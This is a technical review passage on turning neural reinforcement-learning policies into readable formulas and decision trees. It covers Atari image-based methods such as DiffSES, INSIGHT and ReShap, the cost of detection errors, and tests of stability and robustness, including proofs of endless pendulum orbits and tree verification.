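The result could mean that PySR missed a good formula, or that no formula of the permitted size can control this robot. The evidence that the search fell short is fairly strong. PySR ran for 20 iterations per fit, half as many as its documentation uses for an example with five inputs and a simple exact answer. The robot has many more inputs, and its formulas were allowed a complexity of up to 90. Acero and Li say that a longer run might improve the formulas, but that the searches were very slow. If every joint has its own formula, 30 episodes of refitting require 360 searches per gait.

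PySR's selection rule may also have lowered the scores. Acero and Li used the default settings, under which PySR can choose a formula with up to 1.5 times the lowest error among the candidates. If it did so here, the most accurate formulas could have had an $R^2$ of around 0.8, still well below the other copies' scores.

The additive models succeed using only functions of one or two inputs, so the teacher's behaviour doesn't depend on complicated combinations of many inputs. A formula could approximate these functions, which is a further reason to suspect that the search is the problem.

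A formula might need a great many symbols to replicate a policy. A weighted sum uses about four nodes per input: the input, its weight, a multiplication and an addition. A limit of 90 nodes therefore allows about 22 inputs, even for a linear policy. The positions, speeds and previous actions of twelve joints already come to 36 numbers, so the limit excludes a linear policy that uses all of them, however long the search runs.

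Including the previous action as an input makes the $R^2$ scores harder to interpret. In the boosted trees, the previous action of some joint was the most important input for nearly every type of joint and gait. Consecutive actions tend to be similar, so a formula can explain much of the variation by repeating the last action with small changes, without capturing how to keep the robot upright. Scoring a rule that only repeats the last action would show how much the formulas improve on it.

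Using the previous action as an input also lets errors persist. Suppose the teacher and the formula both carry over 80 percent of the previous action, and the formula adds an error of $e$ whenever it acts. The error builds up to $5e$ if the formula acts alone, but peaks at about $2.8e$ if the teacher takes every second action. This could be one reason control worsens as the teacher acts less often, although distribution shift would produce the same pattern. The importance scores describe the boosted trees, not the formulas, and the additive models ranked the inputs differently.

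The experiment therefore shows only that a short search failed, and a longer one might succeed. Raising the limit on complexity, running the search for longer, and fitting the formulas again without the previous action would help. Even successful formulas might be too long to be worth reading, since twelve formulas with 90 nodes each contain more than a thousand symbols.

### Making the search smaller

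Input selection is the simplest remedy. Reducing BipedalWalker's inputs from 24 to 6 lowers the bound for one action by a factor of about three billion. But selection can remove an input that matters only in an emergency. In recordings of a teacher that never tips over, a signal that the robot is tipping will look unimportant, and the previous action will look very important. A better way to test an input is to hold it constant while the teacher controls the robot, push the robot occasionally, and see whether the return falls. Selection doesn't reduce the number of actions, so it can't make a joint search over twelve formulas easy.

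Symmetry has the best evidence, because the experiment with 128 legs compares the same methods with and without sharing. It works when the parts of a machine are alike and do the same job. A formula whose inputs come only from its own leg and the hull can't respond directly when a neighbouring leg breaks. This is a drawback, because Fransen and colleagues give tolerance of hardware failures as a reason for having many legs. The A1 would be harder, because its front and hind legs do different jobs when it bounds, and its left and right legs must move differently when it turns. One could still try three shared formulas instead of twelve, or six if the front and hind legs need different ones. The offsets would also need explaining, because they determine how the legs coordinate.

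Additive structure can turn one long search into several short ones. Suppose a BipedalWalker formula is a sum of six parts with five tokens each. If we ignore the plus signs, a search for all six parts together has at most $35^{30}$ candidates, or about $10^{46}$. If the parts can be fitted separately, the bound is $6 \times 35^5$, or about 300 million. An additive model allows this because it learns a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression can then fit each curve in turn. Acero and Li stopped at the curves, which a person can already plot and read. Single-input curves aren't always enough, since the good pendulum formulas multiply pairs of inputs. A controller that multiplies three or more inputs would need larger terms, so splitting the search would shrink it less.

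Another option is to leave part of the policy neural. This can preserve performance. In the A1 results, formulas that fail alone work well when the teacher chooses every second action. But the network still has to run, and any proof about the robot's behaviour has to cover both controllers. Giving the network and the formulas separate tasks is easier to justify. For example, DSP's anchoring could stop before every joint has a formula, and a reader would still know how some of the joints respond. A network can also reduce a large input, such as a camera image, to a few numbers and leave the choice of action to a formula.

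## Images and other raw inputs

A network that plays an Atari game from the screen usually receives the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels, for a total of 28,224 inputs, compared with three for the pendulum. The number of candidate formulas grows with the number of inputs, so a search over pixels would be very slow.

### Why a formula over pixels doesn't help

In Pong, a single pixel has no stable meaning. It may be bright because it shows the ball, a paddle, or part of the score. When the ball moves a few pixels, a different set of inputs becomes bright. A rule such as "move up if the pixel in row 40, column 60 is bright" applies only when something covers that pixel.

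To find the ball's height, a formula has to combine all the pixels, for example by averaging the row numbers of the bright ones. An expression tree whose operators take two arguments needs 7,055 operators to connect the 7,056 pixels of one frame, so it has at least 14,111 nodes, while PySR's default limit is 30. The averaging formula would also fail when the paddles are on the screen, because it would include their pixels in the average.

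One way around this is to add operators that take the whole image as input. Wilson and colleagues did this in 2018 with programs that could compute statistics of the image, such as its skewness. Their programs scored 20 out of 21 on Pong, but only 13 on Breakout, where networks score in the hundreds. When the skewness of the screen controls the paddle, it is also hard to tell what in the game the program is responding to.

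### Perception first, then the formula

Policies that take images as input are usually split into two stages. A perception stage turns the image into a short list of objects with their positions and speeds, and a formula or program then computes the action from that list. The perception stage can be a neural network or something hand-built, such as a routine that searches the screen for a stored picture of a ball. Kohler and colleagues' tree programs for Atari also start from lists of objects.

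Zheng, Sharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate what part of such a formula might compute in Pong:

$$y_{\text{aim}} = y_{\text{ball}} + c\,v_y\,(x_{\text{paddle}} - x_{\text{ball}})$$

Suppose the ball is 60 pixels from the paddle and each frame brings it 2 pixels closer and 1 pixel lower. With $c = 1/2$, the formula predicts that the ball will arrive 30 pixels below its current height, so the paddle should move there. The formula ignores bounces off the walls, but it is easy to understand.

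### Symbolic visual reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues call their method DiffSES. It has three stages:

1. PPO, a standard training algorithm, trains the teacher to play from the images.
2. An object detector called SPACE, which learns from unlabelled frames, lists the objects on the screen. The method keeps the 16 it is most confident about and records two coordinates and two velocities for each, which gives 64 inputs. Genetic programming then fits one formula per action to the teacher's outputs on 2,000 samples.
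3. The formulas play the game and improve by reward. As in DSP's anchoring, the search changes one action's formula at a time. Some of the changes are gradient steps on the constants, and the rest are ordinary mutations and crossovers.

| Game | Formulas | PPO teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Circus Charlie | 3,549 | 4,580 |
| Astro Robo Sasa | 1,256 | 966 |
| Airstriker | 421 | 383 |
| Seaquest | 191 | 208 |
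| Adventure Island 3 | 3,250 | 3,000 |

The formulas beat their teachers on three of the five games, but some of the teachers were probably weak. In a later comparison, networks scored about 1,800 on Seaquest, nine times the teacher's score. Zheng and colleagues allowed only one life per game, which lowers scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The third stage was important. On a game that appears to be Pong, the full method scored 20.2, compared with 12.2 without the gradient steps and 6.4 when all the formulas changed at once without the teacher's help. The resulting formulas also chose actions in different proportions from the teacher, so they are better described as new policies than as copies.

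Separating perception from control seems to help a policy carry over to a similar game. Zheng and colleagues ran the detector and formulas from Adventure Island 3 unchanged on Adventure Island 2, which looks somewhat different. The formulas scored 1,950, or 60 percent of their original score, while no version of the PPO teacher scored above 150. The difference is large, but it comes from only one pair of games.

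The formulas were harder to read for more difficult games. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may be a general trade-off between simplicity and performance.

### Letting the reward improve perception

DiffSES freezes its detector before the search for formulas begins, so if the detector locates the scenery precisely but the ball imprecisely, nothing later corrects it. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced INSIGHT, which trains perception and formulas together.

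The researchers first recorded 10,000 frames from a trained agent and used two existing vision models to find and track the objects in them. They then trained a small network to predict the objects' coordinates directly from the image. The network outputs two coordinates for each of up to 256 objects in each of four frames, so the formulas have 2,048 possible inputs.

During the main training, a neural policy plays the game and learns from the reward. It uses the perception network's internal signals, which can carry more information than the coordinates. The formulas use only the coordinates and are trained to match the neural policy's action probabilities. They come from a network of operators like ESPL's, with a penalty that removes most of the connections. Training the policy and the formulas also adjusts the perception network, while a separate loss keeps its coordinates close to the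 recorded ones.

The table gives average scores over three training runs. The last column is the average error in the positions of the objects the formulas use, as a percentage of the screen's width or height.

| Game | INSIGHT's formulas | Neural network | DSP with coordinates | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | −1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 355 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 41 | 6.7 |
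| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 558 | 0.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 223 | 8.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 193 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 21.5 | 14.8 |
| MsPacman | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,937 | 4.3 |

INSIGHT matches the network on all nine games. Its leads over the network are less certain, because the network's scores varied a lot between runs (on Enduro, the standard deviation was larger than the average). On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, INSIGHT succeeded in 63 percent of attempts and the network in 49 percent. This is the best evidence that equations can replace the decision-making part of a policy that starts from images.

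The comparison with DSP is less fair because DSP was designed for tasks with a few dozen inputs at most, and Luo and colleagues gave it coordinates from the perception network as it was before the main training. DSP's low scores mainly show that coordinates alone don't make the search easy.

When Luo and colleagues froze the perception network, returns fell on all five games in their main comparison. Training the network with the reward also reduced the position error on eight of the nine games, including a drop from 3.1 to 1.3 percent on Pong. But the error covers only the objects that the formulas use, which may differ between the two versions.

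The exception is Breakout, where training more than doubled the error, from 2.5 to 5.4 percent. This may be because the perception network learned to shift the reported positions in ways that suit the formulas. If so, a variable labelled as the ball's height would no longer match it exactly, which would mislead a reader of the formula.

The equations are also long. One for Pong has more than twenty terms, mostly products and squares of the two paddles' heights at different moments. The ball's coordinates have small coefficients or do not appear at all. Luo and colleagues conclude that the policy exploits the opponent, whose paddle follows a fixed rule and so reveals where the ball is going. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) had also found a misalignment in Pong agents by inspecting policies built on lists of objects. Finding this shortcut is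 a benefit of named inputs. A policy that relies on the opponent's paddle would probably fail against a different opponent, and its score of 20.9 does not reflect this weakness.

### Reading the game's memory

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and some of them hold the positions of objects. Using these bytes as inputs removes the object detector and its errors, so the experiment tests the formulas alone. This works only for games where someone has already identified what the bytes represent.

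*The Performance of Symbolic Regression based on Deep Double Q-Networks*, from a journal for student research, describes an attempt to copy networks this way. For Pong, the inputs were the heights of the two paddles, the ball's coordinates, and the latest change in each. Two networks trained on these inputs averaged 14.6 and 17.5 on a scale from −21 to 21. The formulas that PySR fitted to their actions averaged −20.6 and −21.0, losing nearly every point. On Seaquest, the formulas averaged 20.75, below the 25.8 average for random play.

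The study's results don't justify its broad conclusion that genetic programming is largely unfit for this job, because it fitted the formulas once to recorded actions, without the repairs that make imitation work. It also coded Pong's three actions as evenly spaced numbers, so a compromise between the two outer actions produces the middle one. The highest-scoring Pong formula omits the height of the agent's own paddle, so it can't determine whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

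The write-up also seems to contain errors. The first formula listed for Seaquest is identical to the first one for Pong, including the constants. Elsewhere, the study reports that the more complex Seaquest formulas score about 112 points, which would be well above random play.

DiffSES is stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. It also used genetic programming and scored 20.2 on Pong with inputs from an imperfect detector, but it used reward to improve the formulas after fitting them. *Neuro-Symbolic Distillation of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abir, 2024) also reports that symbolic copies of Pong and LunarLander networks reached comparable accuracy. That thesis is closed to outside readers until August 2027, so few people can check the claim.

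### ReShap and features without names

Some methods skip the list of objects and use the numbers a network computes internally. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained networks on the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, with an encoder that compresses the four frames into 16 numbers. They recorded these numbers and the networks' actions over 1,000 episodes, then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the data. They also computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs, to explain the decisions but not to fit the models.

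The table gives each model's return as a percentage of its network's return. LunarLander is included as a contrast because it has eight named inputs and no images. DQN, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm.

| Game and network | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74 | 64 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87 | 42 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 103 | 107 | about 0 |
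| RoadRunner, DQN | 99 | 91 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82 | 99 | −258 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 46 | 198 | −1,471 |

Linear regression fails because, like the formulas in the game-memory study, it predicts the action's number. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If left and right are equally likely, the model predicts their average, 2, and fires the main engine.

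A third algorithm, A2C, produced Atari networks that chose the same action at every step, so any model could copy them perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly ignore those results. Percentages of a network's return still mean little unless the network plays well.

The encoder did most of the computation behind the trees' strong results on Atari. Qian and colleagues used Stable-Baselines3, a software library whose standard image policy has only one linear layer after the encoder. If they kept that design, the simple models replaced only that layer, which was already simple.

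The resulting trees are hard to learn anything from. One path in the MsPacman tree chooses action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Nobody knows what these features measure. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the path, it could only restate these conditions. By contrast, a path in the LunarLander tree is easy to understand: it fires the main engine when the craft is falling and isn't rotating much to one side.

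The paper also cuts its trees off at three levels to fit them on the page, but the scores come from the full trees, so the printed trees are not the policies that were scored.

Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action the MsPacman tree would choose in four cases, and to rate their trust in it. Following a tree only requires comparing numbers, so correct answers would not show that people understood the policy. The questions also don't seem to match the printed tree, because they give values in the thousands for features 2 and 12, whereas features in the paper's worked examples rarely have values above 12.

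Formulas over unnamed features are therefore readable only in that a person can calculate their output. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and plan to use vision-language models to find better ones. One could also move a single object around the screen and record which features change. This would help if each feature tracked one object, but networks often spread information about an object over many features.

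### What detection errors cost

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of a worse detector in Adventure Island 3. They stopped the detector's training early at three points and learned new formulas for each version. Average precision is a standard score for detectors, with a maximum of 100.

| Detector's training | Average precision | Return of the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 41.7 | 1,091 |
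| 50 percent | 68.2 | 2,271 |
| 80 percent | 77.9 | 2,681 |
| Complete | 85.5 | 3,250 |

The 80-percent detector has 9 percent less precision than the complete one, but its formulas have an 18 percent lower return. Training could adapt these formulas to their detector's faults, so a detector that deteriorated after training could reduce the return even more.

They also hid objects from a finished policy for Circus Charlie, in which a character riding a lion jumps through rings of fire. Hiding unimportant objects all the time had no effect, but hiding the important ones 30 percent of the time cut the score from 7,690 to 4,200. Only the relative drop is informative, because the starting score is more than twice the 3,549 that they report for the same game elsewhere. The detector also often split a ring into four pieces, but this was harmless because the formula used the same piece every time.

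More recent evidence comes from language models that play Atari games with the help of object coordinates. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) added random errors of 16 to 20 pixels to the true coordinates, and scores on games such as Pong and Breakout fell by roughly 30 to 40 percent. With twice the error, the coordinates were no more useful than the image alone. These numbers may not carry over to formulas, because a language model can check the coordinates against the image.

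A formula that uses speeds could be much more sensitive to errors in position. If the perception stage computes the ball's speed from its last two positions, and each position has an independent error of one pixel, the speed has an error of about 1.4 pixels per frame. The Pong formula above multiplies that speed by the 30 frames until the ball arrives, so its aim is off by about 43 pixels. A constant error of one pixel would cancel out of the speed and shift the aim by only one pixel. Averaging over more frames reduces the random error, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks* recommends Kalman filters, a standard way to do this.

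The same study found that neural policies with an imperfect detector did about as well as before on every game tested except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) extracted rules from policies that use a trained detector. But detectors can be least reliable at the most important moments in a game. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) traces unstable training largely to shifts in how the model represents objects when they interact. In Pong, that would happen when the ball reaches the paddle.

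### What never reaches the formula

Even a perfect detector leaves out some information. In MsPacman, the ghosts turn blue when the player can eat them. INSIGHT's formulas receive only positions, so they can't separate dangerous ghosts from edible ones unless the perception network lists a blue ghost as a separate object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) warns of unexpected failures when this kind of information is lost. Missing objects can also be ambiguous. DiffSES fills their places with zeros, but zero is also a valid coordinate at the edge of the screen. INSIGHT avoids this ambiguity by predicting whether each object is present.

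A good list of objects also doesn't prevent a policy from learning the wrong rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used simplified versions of Atari games to test policies that take objects as input. Object inputs helped mainly when a game's appearance changed, and the policies still relied on shortcuts when its rules changed.

The perception stage is still a neural network that nobody can read. A proof that the formula always moves the paddle towards the ball holds only if the perception stage gets the coordinates right, and proving that it does so for every possible image is as hard as the original problem. The formula's speed advantage can also disappear. INSIGHT, for example, takes 2 milliseconds per decision, the same as the network it was compared with.

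Splitting the policy makes faults easier to locate. If the agent misses the ball, an engineer can compare the reported coordinates with the true ones. If they match, the mistake is in the formula, which a person can inspect.

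## Testing stability and robustness

A controller can have a good average return and still fail badly from a few starting positions, or in a simulator that differs slightly from the one it was tuned in. Several tests can reveal these failures, and it makes sense to run the easiest first: measuring the return from fresh starting positions, then searching for the worst start, then changing the simulator's settings, and finally, if the equations of motion are available, trying to prove how the controlled system behaves.

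### Fresh starts and worst starts

Even if a controller succeeds in all 100 random episodes from fresh starts, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the general point that testing alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions.

Searching for bad starting states finds them faster than random sampling does. Cyranka and colleagues held each pendulum controller fixed and searched for the starting states with the lowest return over 1,000 steps, using CMA-ES, the evolutionary method they had used to tune constants. In the training simulator, the worst return was −426 for the deep network, −874 for DSP's formula, −927 for a ten-unit network distilled from the deep network, and −9,870 for a nine-operator formula of their own.

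The −9,870 is less alarming than it looks. It is exactly what a rod earns by hanging motionless for 1,000 steps. At the very bottom, $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ are both zero, so every term in the formula is zero and the motor stays off. The slightest nudge would free the rod. (Cyranka and colleagues say that their search finds only stable solutions, but this one is unstable.)

A shorter formula in the same study has a more serious fault. It simplifies to

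$$a = -6.65\sin\theta - 2.73\,\omega\cos\theta$$

The sine term always pushes the rod towards the top by the shortest route, but the motor is too weak to lift it that way from low down. At about 24 degrees from the bottom, full torque exactly balances gravity. From one start near that angle at low speed, the rod hovers there for all 1,000 steps and the return is −7,483. The speed term is supposed to rock the rod free, but at such low speeds it is too small to bring the torque below the motor's limit. This start and others close to it are within the task's normal range.

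### An eigenvalue test for cart-pole

An eigenvalue test shows whether a system returns to rest after a small disturbance. Near the upright position, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, so linear equations describe the motion well. For the standard cart-pole, the pole's angular acceleration is approximately

$$\ddot\theta = 15.8\,\theta - 1.46\,F$$

where $F$ is the force on the cart in newtons. With no force, a small tilt grows or shrinks in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda^2 = 15.8$, so $\lambda$ is 3.97 or −3.97. These rates are eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that a disturbance grows, and at 3.97 per second a tilt doubles every 0.17 seconds. The cart contributes two more eigenvalues, both zero, because nothing slows it down or pulls it back to the centre.

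DSP's formula for this task is $a = 10\,\theta + \dot\theta$. According to *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, it changes the four eigenvalues from (−3.97, 3.97, 0, 0) to (−29.6, −14.3, 0, 0). The arithmetic is easy to check. The published values correspond to a force of 30 newtons per unit of action, which gives

$$\ddot\theta = -423\,\theta - 43.9\,\dot\theta$$

and therefore $\lambda^2 + 43.9\lambda + 423 = 0$, whose solutions are −29.6 and −14.3. The growing direction has gone, and the slower of the two remaining rates halves a disturbance every 0.05 seconds.

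It doesn't follow that the whole system is stable. This kind of inference relies on the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system near a rest point behaves like its linear approximation only if no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Here two eigenvalues are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole system. It does apply to the pole alone, because the cart's position and speed don't appear in the pole's equation, so the formula keeps the pole up after a small disturbance.

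The formula does not stabilise the cart, because it contains neither the cart's position nor its speed. If the pole is upright and the cart is rolling at 0.3 metres per second, the formula gives zero force and the cart keeps rolling. Starting from the centre, it passes the 2.4-metre limit after eight seconds and the episode ends.

This hardly affects the usual score. In the standard task, every starting value lies within 0.05 of zero, so the linear equations give a final drift of at most 0.14 metres per second, and the cart can't reach the limit in 500 steps (ten seconds). In the 1,000-step version, the cart would reach it only from starts in an extreme corner of the range, and after about 870 steps at the earliest. A longer episode or an occasional push would expose the fault, and adding suitable terms for the cart's position and speed could correct it.

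### Changing the simulator

A simulator advances the equations of motion in small time steps, using one of several schemes. *Explicit Euler* moves the rod using its old speed and then updates the speed. *Semi-implicit Euler* updates the speed first and moves the rod using the new one. Suppose the rod turns at 1 radian per second, gains 2 radians per second every second, and the step is 0.05 seconds. The explicit scheme moves the rod by 0.05 radians and the semi-implicit scheme by 0.055. Both approximate the same pendulum, and the difference between them shrinks as the steps get smaller.

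The standard pendulum simulator is semi-implicit with a step of 0.05 seconds. Cyranka and colleagues ran each controller in that simulator and then, without retraining, in three variants. They included DSP's formula,

$$a = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27$$

The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
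|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| Ten-unit network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| DSP's formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |

In the training simulator, DSP's formula performs as well as the deep network. Under the explicit scheme, the formula loses another 553 points, while the network improves slightly. DSP's formula divides by $\cos\theta$, which is zero when the rod is horizontal, but this can't fully explain the loss, because the two tuned formulas do about as badly without such a division.

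Halving the step doubles the number of steps in the same ten seconds, so even an unchanged performance loses twice as many points. The network's −298 with the shorter step is twice its −149. DSP's formula scores −318 in the same column, so halving the step on its own did little harm on average. Cyranka and colleagues describe the formula's performance as changing dramatically there too, but the average scores support that description only for the change of scheme.

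### Bad orbits that never end

The low averages come partly from episodes in which the rod never settles. Under DSP's formula and the explicit scheme, the rod can spin in full circles, passing over the top every 28 steps.

Cyranka and colleagues also found the orbit at finer time steps in both integration schemes. This suggests that it is not just an artifact of the coarse 0.05-second step or of explicit Euler's tendency to add energy to a swinging pendulum.

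| Step | Time per circle, explicit | Time per circle, semi-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 1.66 s | 2.02 s |
| 0.005 s | 1.79 s | 1.99 s |
| 0.0025 s | 1.80 s | 1.90 s |
| 0.001 s | 1.84 s | 1.87 s |

Both columns converge to about 1.85 seconds. This suggests that the orbit comes from the pendulum's own equations, and that the training simulator's coarse time steps hid it. If so, the formula could make a real rod go round in circles, even though it looked as good as the network in the training simulator.

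The formula suggests how the rod could keep spinning. When the rod moves fast, the term $-3.12\,\omega/\cos\theta$ dominates. In the lower half of the circle, $\cos\theta$ is negative, so the motor pushes in the direction of motion, which is how the controller swings the rod up. In the upper half, the motor brakes. If the motor adds as much energy in the lower half as it removes in the upper half, the rod goes over the top and comes round again at the same speed.

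DSP's formula is still locally stable. Near the top, it makes the rod's acceleration roughly $-46.4\,\theta - 9.4\,\omega + 0.8$. The eigenvalues are $-4.7 \pm 5.0i$, and because their real part is negative, the rod spirals in to rest about one degree from upright. It also does so in both integration schemes at the 0.05-second step. But the linear equations hold only until the motor reaches its limit, which for a rod at rest happens about six degrees from the top. The eigenvalues don't describe the rod's motion in the other 348 degrees of the circle, and a spinning rod crosses the stable region too fast to stay there.

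### How a computer can prove that an orbit exists

A simulation can't show that an orbit lasts forever. It runs for a limited time and rounds every number, so an orbit that seems to repeat might be drifting slowly. Cyranka and colleagues therefore used *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to contain it. For example, multiplying a number between 0.1 and 0.2 by one between 3 and 4 gives a number between 0.3 and 0.8.

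The bounds widen with every step. To follow one pendulum solution for 1,000 steps, the researchers needed 163 bits of precision, compared with 53 in ordinary computer arithmetic. More precision would not help with an endless orbit, so they turned the question into a finite set of equations. Let $g$ be the rule that advances the simulator by one step, and let an orbit consist of the states $x_1, \dots, x_m$. Then

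$$x_2 = g(x_1),\quad x_3 = g(x_2),\quad \dots,\quad x_1 + (2\pi, 0) = g(x_m)$$

The last equation requires the rod to be back where it began after one full turn. An orbit of 28 steps has 56 unknowns, an angle and a speed for each state. If the equations have an exact solution, the motion repeats exactly forever.

The proof starts from an approximate solution and shows that a true one must lie close by. The same method can prove that 2 has a square root near 1.414. Write the equation as $G(x) = x^2 - 2 = 0$ and take $A = 0.3536$, which is roughly one divided by the slope of $G$ at 1.414. The proof needs three bounds:

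- $Y = 0.000214$, the size of $A\,G(1.414)$, which measures how badly the guess misses;
- $Z_0 = 0.00002$, the difference between 1 and $A$ times the slope at the guess;
- $Z_2 = 0.0071$, the most that $A$ times the slope can change within a distance of 0.01.

If $Z_0 + Z_2$ is below 1 and $Y/(1 - Z_0 - Z_2)$ is at most 0.01, then exactly one true solution lies within 0.01 of the guess. Here the quotient is 0.00022, so the square root exists and 1.414 is within about 0.00022 of it. For the pendulum, $x$ is the list of 56 numbers and $A$ is a matrix. Interval arithmetic ensures that rounding can't invalidate the bounds.

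Cyranka and colleagues proved that such orbits exist for DSP's formula under both schemes, though not at the semi-implicit scheme's original step size. The gradient-tuned formula has them even in the simulator used to tune it. Every step on the proven orbits for DSP's formula lowers the return by at least about 0.2 points, so the return falls without limit as the episode gets longer. The theorem establishes only that an orbit exists. The evidence that orbits also draw in nearby states comes from ordinary simulations, in which some starting states led to circling.

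### Larger controllers and worst cases

Average returns on cart-pole swing-up follow the same pattern. Switching from the simulator's explicit scheme to the semi-implicit one lowers the formula's return from 334 to 220, a 25-unit network's from 333 to 273, and the deep network's from 383 to 381.

To find the worst cases, the researchers switched off the rule that ends the episode when the cart leaves the track and subtracted half the squared speeds of the cart and pole from the reward at each step. The table gives the lowest scores over 2,000 steps.

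| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −11,204 |
| 25-unit network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −798,442 |
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −396,075 |

Like DSP's formula for ordinary cart-pole, this formula ignores the cart's position and velocity. It uses only the sine of the pole's angle and the angular velocity, and in one of the bad runs the pole stands almost upright while the cart speeds away. But the small network's worst case under the semi-implicit scheme is 65 times as bad as the formula's, and the deep network's with the shorter step is 35 times as bad. These ratios are rough, because a theorem in the paper gives penalties for the formula ten times those in the paper's table. Even with the larger penalty, the small network's worst case is about seven times as bad. The scores also include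 the time after the cart has left the track, when the real task would already be over.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters. (They write in the introduction that the two are inversely proportional, but the rest of the paper makes clear that this is a slip.) Their results fit the conclusion for average returns after a change of simulator on both tasks, but not for worst cases on swing-up. There, the small network usually does better than the formula but occasionally does far worse. Over 100 random episodes under the semi-implicit scheme, its average penalty was less than half the formula's, but its standard deviation was 9,670, compared with 720 for the formula.

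The number of parameters may not be the cause. Tuning the formulas' constants in one simulator could have fitted them too closely to its numerical errors, whereas the deep network was trained by a different procedure. All ten pendulum formulas, which have between 7 and 19 operators, have proven endless orbits under the explicit scheme, so adding terms did not remove the problem within that range. A better experiment would train networks of many sizes in the same way, repeat each run several times, and tune the formulas on several simulators at once.

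The deep networks have endless orbits too. Cyranka and colleagues proved that the swing-up network has them under both schemes, and they believe this is the first such proof for a deep network. In those orbits the pole wobbles within about 3.5 degrees of upright, which does little harm. Formulas were easier to prove things about, as their advocates hope. The researchers could rigorously bound the penalties for the formulas' bad runs but not for the deep network's, because the intervals grew too wide as they passed through its layers.

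### Proofs of safety for trees

The proofs about formulas above establish faults, but researchers have more often proved good behaviour for decision trees. Each leaf of a tree applies one simple rule in a region with straight edges, so a solver can check the regions one at a time. Bastani and colleagues used this approach to prove that their corrected tree never loses simplified Pong. They showed that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it is back there within 40 steps, and repeating that argument covers a game of any length. The solver took under five seconds.

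Their results for cart-pole were more limited. Using a linear approximation of the motion, they proved that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up for ten steps, which is a fifth of a second in the standard simulator. They also found that neither the tree nor the network it copied was stable, although both had perfect scores. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so neither controller was trained to bring the system to rest.

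Bastani and colleagues copied a controller from classical control theory instead. They proved that the resulting tree is stable by finding a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling. For example, if $x$ shrinks by 2 percent a step, $x^2$ is such a function because it falls by about 4 percent a step. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers all starting states where all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. It relies on a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, which is very accurate this close to the goal.

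Finding a Lyapunov function is usually the hard part of proving stability. *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate candidate functions as formulas, and argues that solvers can check these more efficiently than neural-network candidates. A formula can therefore help prove stability even when the policy is not a formula.

### Using failed proofs to repair a policy

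*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extended the cart-pole proofs well beyond ten steps. Its verifier begins with a box containing every possible starting state and splits it according to the tree's tests. If the first test is whether the pole leans right, for example, the verifier splits the box at that boundary. It keeps splitting until each piece leads to a single action, then uses interval arithmetic to calculate a new box containing every state that piece could reach next. It repeats this for up to 200 steps and discards any box that lies inside another with the same action. If no box touches an unsafe state, the tree is safe from every starting state.

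When a box touches an unsafe state, the method traces it back ten steps and retrains the tree, starting half the training episodes in that earlier region, which ordinary training might never visit. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The trees reached the same level after two rounds as they did after ten rounds of retraining without the failed cases.

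In the mountain car task, the aim was to prove that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps. Of 60 runs, 53 turned a tree that had failed verification into one that passed. These proofs cover every starting position in the task, while the earlier proofs König and colleagues use for comparison covered 15 to 30 percent of them.

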